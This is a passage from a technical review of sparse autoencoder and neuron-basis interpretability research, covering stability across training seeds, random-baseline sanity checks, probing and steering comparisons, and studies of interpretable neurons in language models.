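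The two main findings can both be true. When k is too small, latents absorb parts of correlated features. A mixed latent like this may keep firing when the text is paraphrased more reliably than a pure one, because it can respond to several things in the text. High sensitivity at k = 32 therefore doesn't prove that a feature is good. When k is too large, the last of the k places go to latents with weak, closely matched scores, and small details of the input determine which of them fire.

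In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), autoencoders with a lower k also took much longer to revive their dead latents, even with the auxiliary loss, and some never revived them all. For finding pure features, the toy results suggest starting with k too high and lowering it, because latents that form under too tight a limit may never separate. For monitoring, where a missed case matters most, the margin is another check, because a latent that usually fires just above the cut-off is a poor detector even if its strongest examples look clear.

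## Retraining and random-baseline tests, 2025 and 2026

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a latent could reflect the studied network, the starting weights or both. The simplest check is to train a second autoencoder on the same activations with a different seed and see which latents appear in both. A stricter check replaces part of the autoencoder with random numbers and measures how far its scores fall.

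### Two runs on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair them, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

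By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, they shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The latent it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions. But a latent with a good description may not reappear after retraining, and any single run misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

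Longer training raised agreement between runs, while greater width and a larger k lowered it. On GPT-2, agreement between runs was higher for L1-trained autoencoders than for top-k ones, even at similar sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this difference on one layer of GPT-2, using 96 seeds in their main top-k experiment. For each latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. This rule ignores the encoder, so it is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. All the autoencoders below have 16,384 latents:

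| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

This instability between runs is the clearest point against top-k so far, since L1 training had done worse than top-k on absorption and on editing single facts. More training doesn't remove it. In the main top-k setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. However, agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are correct. An L1 penalty favours merging features that often occur together, so every run could merge the same pair.

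### Can better training make runs agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement, and that well-chosen training can achieve it. They measure consistency with the mean correlation coefficient, an average similarity between paired directions. *SynthSAEBench* uses the same measure to compare one run with the true features, while *Position* uses it to compare two runs. Top-k autoencoders trained on a language model scored about 0.80, and higher scores were associated with more similar descriptions of the paired latents.

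A score of 0.80 isn't comparable to a shared fraction of 30% or 42%, because the score is an average similarity. If 60% of latents had an exact match and the other 40% had partners with a similarity of 0.5, the score would be 0.80 and the shared fraction would be 60%.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect top-k training to produce matching dictionaries. Suppose two dictionaries both reproduce a rich enough set of inputs exactly, using k latents each time, and neither can build the same vector from two different sets of k activations. Then the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their latents, by a known theorem. Top-k training enforces the limit of k latents, which an L1 penalty doesn't. In a test with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, three active at a time, top-k directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97,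 compared with 0.63 for L1.

Those autoencoders had the correct width and k, which nobody knows for a real network. The theorem also relies on a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ inputs, which is 940,800 for the toy problem but about $10^{363}$ for an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and k = 64. It also assumes exact reconstruction, which real autoencoders don't achieve. The theorem shows how agreement could arise, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on a language model.

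Song and colleagues found top-k more consistent than L1 in the settings they chose, while Paulo and Belrose found L1 more consistent, and Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out this conflict and cite a suggestion that dead latents explain part of it. A dead latent may stay close to its random starting direction, so it would match a latent from another run only by chance. An L1-trained autoencoder with many dead latents would look inconsistent even if its live latents matched across runs.

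### Different latents for the same thing

When a latent fails to reappear on retraining, the second run may have learned nothing in that region of activation space, or it may have divided the region differently. For example, one run might cover a plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, and another might use the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Both can reproduce every point in the plane with at most two active latents, yet no latent has a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

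Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this on GPT-2. Unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than stable ones, and the main directions they spanned in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Top-k autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

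The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. To allow for their rarity, the team deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, but this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than deleting the stable ones did.

One remedy is to pool several runs. The team collected decoder directions from independent runs, removed near-duplicates and used the 16,384 most reproducible ones to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief tuning, this autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its latents were more reproducible. However, the method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

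### Archetypal and aligned training

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to get agreement from a single run by restricting the decoder. They found that top-k autoencoders trained on the vision model DINOv2 with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.5. In their archetypal autoencoder, each decoder direction has to be a weighted average of real data points:

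$$D = WA$$

The rows of $A$ are data points, and each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that add up to 1. With the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, a latent could have the direction (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1). In practice, $A$ contains the centres of clusters in the data, and a relaxed version lets each direction lie slightly outside the permitted region. Fel and colleagues reported that this made training runs much more alike without worsening reconstruction.

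Brzozowski and Chung trace the improvement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with its decoder set to the same cluster centres, so the decoders were identical before training started. They tested this on DINOv2 and Pythia-160M. Distance here is 1 minus the average similarity between two runs, so lower is better:

| Version | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
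|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary top-k, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary top-k autoencoder that starts from the same cluster centres beats the archetypal one on both measures. Runs that start out identical also can't show that training brings them together. Brzozowski and Chung then gave the archetypal runs different random starts on Pythia. The distance between these runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary top-k runs reached about 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence. The tests cover only rabbit pictures and one layer of a small language model, at default settings, so the restriction may do better elsewhere.

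*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. A shared initialization may also affect its results. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the fully trained version rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. For L1, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction at 50 million tokens was already close to the full-data level, so it is a poor guide to whether the latents have stopped changing. In two of the three matched L1 pairs the paper gives as examples, the latent has the same index in both autoencoders. That would almost never happen with independent initializations, so at least the L1 figures may overstate the agreement.

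Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a different constraint, which links each latent's encoder row to its decoder direction:

$$W_{\mathrm{enc},i}\cdot W_{\mathrm{dec},i}=1$$

Under this constraint, if an input is just latent $i$'s decoder direction multiplied by some strength, the latent's score equals that strength, apart from any bias. The constraint is weaker than tying the encoder to the decoder, as Bozoukov did on InceptionV1, because the encoder row can still tilt away from an overlapping feature.

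Brzozowski and Chung chose the value 1 after examining public autoencoders, where the product was near 1 for many latents. It was near zero for a substantial group, which they regard as artefacts of training. The product correlated at 0.65 with how well a larger autoencoder rediscovered the latent, and at 0.32 with an automatic interpretability score.

In L1-trained ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents, aligned training cut the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none and improved reconstruction. It also reduced dead latents in top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and improved their reconstruction over part of the range of sparsity tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it improved agreement between seeds for ReLU and top-k autoencoders, and for top-k the difference appeared early in training. Some of that improvement may come from having fewer dead latents. The seed comparison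 didn't include BatchTopK.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Retraining shows whether a latent comes back. It doesn't show whether the usual quality scores depend on having learned the right latents at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three deliberately handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns.
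- The partly frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They applied these to BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU autoencoders at several levels of sparsity, and to top-k at one level. Most tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with some on a later layer and on Llama 3 8B. These are the BatchTopK results at layer 12 with 160 active latents, where causal editing is the RAVEL test from SAEBench:

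| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Partly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In a test of automatic interpretability where guessing would score 0.50, the partly frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

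Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these comparisons use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches trained autoencoders on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, and the editing score comes from the partly frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. The frozen decoder in the table also benefited from random directions that followed the spread of real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, its explained variance fell to 0.430.

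In the paper's own significance tests, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. At the later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so that test could hardly distinguish them.

Still, the gaps are small. On single-latent probing, the best baseline trails by 0.029, less than the 0.035 that Chanin's audit found was needed to reliably distinguish two autoencoders. An autoencoder with random decoder directions shouldn't come that close if the test measures how well those directions were learned.

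### What a partly frozen decoder can still learn

A similarity of 0.8 sounds close to random, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature's direction at right angles to it. The latent may then move to

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which has length 1, a similarity of 0.8 with its start and a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can get much closer to the feature than chance would put it. The encoder is completely free as well. It can learn exactly when the feature is present, and interpretability scores and probing depend only on the encoder.

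Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within the permitted distance of a given feature is below $10^{-300}$. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that points partly along it. Their stricter tests are better evidence for their view. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers the highest possible overlap in the example from 0.6 to about 0.31. In BatchTopK autoencoders, this change reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but the single-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

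They chose 0.8 because fully trained autoencoders seemed to behave similarly. A tenth of the way through training, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 0.82 of the variance, close to its final 0.86, while many of its decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 to their random starting directions.

This could help explain why seeds disagree. If each run's latent is 0.8 times its own random direction plus 0.6 times a shared feature, the two latents have a similarity of only about 0.36. With a matching cut-off of 0.7, they would count as different even though both runs had found the feature. To match, each latent would need a similarity of about 0.84 with the feature. The measurement covers only early training, so it doesn't show how much of the random start remains at the end, but the explanation is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases agreement.

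### Are the metrics or the autoencoders at fault?

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how sparse autoencoders are currently evaluated, not as a rejection of them. They also answer a likely objection, that latents might represent features in groups instead of singly. Such groups should score well when probes use five latents, but the best baselines trailed by only 3% to 8%. People also label and edit latents one at a time, so meaning that exists only in groups wouldn't justify those uses.

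In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where the true features are known, top-k recovered them almost perfectly only when all were equally common. When the most common were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest, top-k recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they found were common ones.

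On real networks, the frozen baselines' results are mainly evidence against the metrics. If the metrics can't detect whether an autoencoder has learned the right features, similar scores for frozen and trained autoencoders can't show that the trained ones failed to learn them. Korznikov and colleagues note that frozen top-k versions also score well on Gemma and infer that top-k's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real networks, but the scores don't support that inference.

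The frozen baselines remove learning from the autoencoder, while Heap and colleagues (2025) removed it from the network being studied by using transformers with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the autoencoders still produced latents with plausible automatic interpretations. This can happen because a random transformer's activations still depend on the words in the text, so a latent can fire reliably on one word and have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing.

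Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and compared agreement between seeds. Autoencoders for the random network could still get high interpretability scores, but their share of stable latents collapsed, while autoencoders for the trained network kept many stable latents. Comparing seeds therefore showed a difference that the interpretability score could miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds together with causal tests. It also advises researchers to present an autoencoder's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

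### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one right decomposition, and that autoencoders recover more of it as they get wider. They assume that a network builds each activation vector by combining a few features from a fixed list, and they call these features atoms. Their main theorem is that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are atoms will recover the most common atoms, and that wider autoencoders will keep these and add rarer ones.

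More exactly, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the $m$ most common. An autoencoder with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder uses the correct number of active latents, that its error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, and that no two atoms always occur together. (A second version allows one feature to imply another.)

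A combined latent becomes awkward when the things it represents appear separately. If trees usually stand beside pavements, one latent for "tree and pavement" saves space, but a tree in a field then needs a second latent to cancel the pavement. Separate latents for trees and pavements handle every case with at most two active.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of the width. Ignoring the constant factor, that gives 64 atoms for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072.

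Peng and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. At a width of 4,096, 73% of the decoder directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every wider autoencoder. The latents that fired most often were the most likely to have such matches. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the directions found by principal component analysis overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by about 1%.

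Some broad latents that had split at medium widths also reappeared at larger widths. The best latent for the letter "a" fired on 96% of texts beginning with "ab" at a width of 512, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents at the smaller widths, so too small a k may have caused it.

### Squaring 70% with 30%

These findings do not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose, because the percentages describe different sets of latents. About 70% of a 4,096-latent autoencoder is roughly 2,900 latents, while the 30% that two runs shared on Llama 3 8B is about 39,000 of 131,072. If every run finds the common features and the seed decides which rare ones it finds, a narrow autoencoder will consist mostly of reproducible latents, while a wide one will contain more of them in total but as a smaller share.

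Two earlier results support this reading. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with width and that the latents firing most often tended to be shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones. Matches are also easier to find when comparing a narrow autoencoder with a wider one, because each latent in the narrow one has more possible partners. For their main figure, Peng and colleagues require only the decoder directions to match, while Paulo and Belrose's rule also covers the encoder.

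Frequency doesn't fully reconcile the two results, because Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of unshared latents that fired more often than the shared ones. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models rather than the internal layers of a language model, and their main experiments varied width and training data, not seeds. A latent that persists may still not be an atom, since two autoencoders could make the same mistake. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues expect the common core to keep expanding. Training several seeds at each width, and counting the shared latents separately for common and rare features, would test both predictions.

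## Comparison with simpler methods and neurons, 2025 and 2026

Most of the comparisons so far have been between autoencoders, but researchers can often do without one. They can detect a known property by fitting a linear probe to the raw activations, or first try to change a model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt. If newer training methods brought latents closer to a network's real features, those latents should outperform these simpler methods on at least some tasks.

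### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder latents improved probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They expected latents to help most when labelled data were scarce or faulty. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B, their main model, have 3,584 dimensions, so an ordinary probe trained on a few dozen examples can easily find a direction that separates those examples by chance. A probe limited to a few latents has fewer ways to do that, and should do well if one of the latents matches the property.

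For each task, they ran the activation vector at the last token of each text through an autoencoder. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. They compared this probe with five methods that work on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

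They then asked whether a researcher who already has the five ordinary methods gains anything by adding the latent probe as a sixth. The researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and that method is then scored on separate test data. For example, if the best ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while the latent probe has 0.91 and 0.87, the researcher would choose the latent probe and get a test AUC 0.02 lower than without it.

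With plenty of balanced data, the latent probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately made one class as rare as 5%. Latents did not meaningfully improve the average score in either case, although the latent probe had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks. When up to half the training labels were wrong, a latent probe did no better than logistic regression.

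Latent probes also tended to generalize worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in a different language. Of its eight latents, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024, and the same pruning raised it by 0.052 on a task about whether a passage answers a question. On a third task, identifying politicians, the team concluded that the probe needed all eight latents, so irrelevant latents explain only some of the failures.

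The faults of L1 training can't explain these results, because the Gemma autoencoders used JumpReLU, and the team repeated its core tests on Llama 3.1 8B autoencoders that used top-k. Among the Gemma autoencoders, width hardly mattered, while a higher L0 gave better probes. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Newer designs had improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, but they didn't seem to do better on those tasks. The researchers also report that latents repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the team had worked hard enough on a simple alternative.

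### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a task with an obvious practical use. The task was to detect harmful user requests, including disguised ones, to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team had developed gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, so it had strong reason to hope for a good result.

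The probes' training data included harmful requests with jailbreaks attached (text meant to get around a model's refusals) and requests that only looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The test data came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that weren't in the training data.

A probe for harmful intent on all the raw activations was nearly perfect, including on the new data. A probe on one latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents did well on data like its training set but distinctly worse on the new data. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also fitted an ordinary probe to the autoencoder's reconstructions, and it too did significantly worse on the new data. This suggests that the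 reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent.

The result doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder learned the wrong features. Gemma may have no single feature for harmful intent. If so, the raw probe succeeds by combining many concepts, and the autoencoder is working as intended. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect harmful requests.

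Because of these results and other negative studies from the same period, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. It thought they were unlikely to transform interpretability and the field had probably invested too much in them. It advised researchers to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on specific faults, and cited Matryoshka training's progress on absorption as a hopeful sign. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2, with Matryoshka autoencoders, nine months later.

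Smith and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual interpretability score, which averages over latents sampled uniformly at random. The few latents that fire very often in top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders hardly affect this average, so the team tried weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

### Steering

*AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers, which is called steering. Its main finding is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

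In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They argue that the benchmark understated how well autoencoders perform, and that much depends on how one selects and labels the latent for a concept. With a supervised procedure for both steps, latents steered almost as well as the benchmark's LoRA reference, which trains a small set of extra weights. When they used only the parts of the procedure that rely on interpretability, the chosen latents still had a surprisingly strong causal link to their labels.

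So the autoencoders did contain useful steering directions, and the earlier studies may have picked the wrong ones. But supervision removes much of the reason to use an autoencoder here, because a researcher with labelled examples of a concept can train a steering method on them directly. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. A higher L0 had also improved Kantamneni and colleagues' probes, so the sparsest autoencoders don't look like the best choice for steering or probing.

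### Autoencoders as a tool for discovery

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that autoencoders may be less effective at probing and steering, but argue that these are the wrong tasks to judge them by, because both start from a concept already named. In their view, an autoencoder's strength is that it produces concepts nobody specified in advance. An auditor could use one to find an unsuspected concept that biases a model's outputs, and a medical researcher could use one to find unknown predictors of a health outcome. A linear probe can do neither, because it needs labels for the concept first.

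In DeepMind's project, the probes on latents revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues had not been looking for this difference, and they cleaned up the data to remove it. This probably helped the raw probes too, since they might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

Simpler methods can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for spurious correlations and dataset errors, then got similar results with ordinary methods. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found their own formatting problem without latents, given more time. Their use for discovery therefore explains why autoencoders can still be useful when probes outperform them, but it doesn't establish that they are the best tool for finding things researchers don't already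 know to look for.

If a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, it makes little difference whether the latent misses some cases or would reappear with another seed, because a researcher can check the hypothesis against data. But Paulo and Belrose found that any single autoencoder misses interpretable latents that another run would find, so the absence of a latent for some bias is weak evidence that the bias is absent.

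In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read activations in a different way. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. After an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, these descriptions led them to malformed training data. The descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of latents, but they sometimes include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions.

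Anthropic also still works on sparse autoencoders. In its June 2026 research notes, it introduced a new variety called turn-averaged autoencoders and described sparse autoencoders in general as a valuable tool.

### A second look at InceptionV1

The case for training an autoencoder rests on superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence Cammarata had helped collect. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced both the car-and-cat neuron and the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons.

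According to the essay, no later neuron recovers the car signal from those dog neurons, so nothing was hidden there. Cammarata has seen no other circuit like this and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. This new explanation would also have to account for the neuron's response to cat legs, and for the whiskers and shiny bodywork that led Olah and colleagues to reject a shared feature.

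The strongest new evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the late layers overflow, and says weak tools for studying those layers made the problem worse. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, using changes that later researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, without interpretability in mind. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

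Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, whereas under superposition it might have covered unrelated things such as sports cars and poodles. Larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting in autoencoders, except that the split occurs in the network itself when it has enough neurons.

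Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. The retraining result is a good reason to doubt that superposition made the late layers confusing, but it leaves two gaps. First, the problem the new architecture solved was not in the early layers, where Gorton's autoencoders separated confusing neurons such as the double-curve one. Second, most people who study a network can't change its design and retrain it. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, though the least legible neurons seemed to have expanded to cover neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

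Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history makes it understandable that one neuron responds to all of them. Someone who sees only the finished neuron would still need more than one phrase to describe when it fires, and a monitor that relied on the neuron would have to tell its meanings apart.

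### Neurons in language models

The essay extends the argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

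The two figures measure different things. Bricken and colleagues' rater penalised a neuron for firing at any strength on unrelated text, while Cammarata's figure depends heavily on how far down the range of activations one looks. Cammarata acknowledges this and gives the example of a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. In the 2024 experiment by Paulo and colleagues, hiding weak activations also raised neurons' scores, though not to the level of autoencoder latents.

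Cammarata's co-workers at Goodfire followed with a more technical study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They made three tests of its MLP neurons, the hidden units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately:

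1. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
2. They traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and grouped these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
3. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. From a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

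The team also tested the descriptions inside the network by switching a neuron off and filling in its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage that such a repair could reverse. Agents could write text that activated a neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

This is broader causal evidence than most studies of autoencoder latents provide. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to reject. A description of a Colorado neuron would pass that test even if it didn't distinguish Colorado from Utah. Some neurons are polysemantic, and Tigges and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The Colorado neuron in one of their examples has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

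The 2.9% figure drew the most specific reply. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | 14,000 |
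| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | 286,000 |

The larger model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. An autoencoder typically describes a layer with tens or hundreds of active latents, though the rise in loss may be larger. Someone who wants to read everything active on a token would still have a very long list of neurons to go through.

The reply also gives reasons to doubt the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that processes every token, and Goodfire's test left it untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns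 that a model has to learn from the prompt. Models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on unusual inputs like these, and an explanation that holds only for ordinary text would be least useful there.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compares neurons directly with latents, which none of the figures above does. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents, and used this to trace circuits through a model's own neurons without training a second network. If circuits are no larger in neurons than in latents, an autoencoder is worth training only if its latents are easier to interpret.

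### Judging a neuron by its output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, interpreted neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. When an MLP neuron fires, it multiplies a single fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of those inputs missed the shared name.

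Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on one occasion, so it is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool used to read the output vectors, which estimates the concepts in a middle layer by averaging over many positions in text. In October 2026, Anthropic noted that some of those positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and presented an improved version of the lens.

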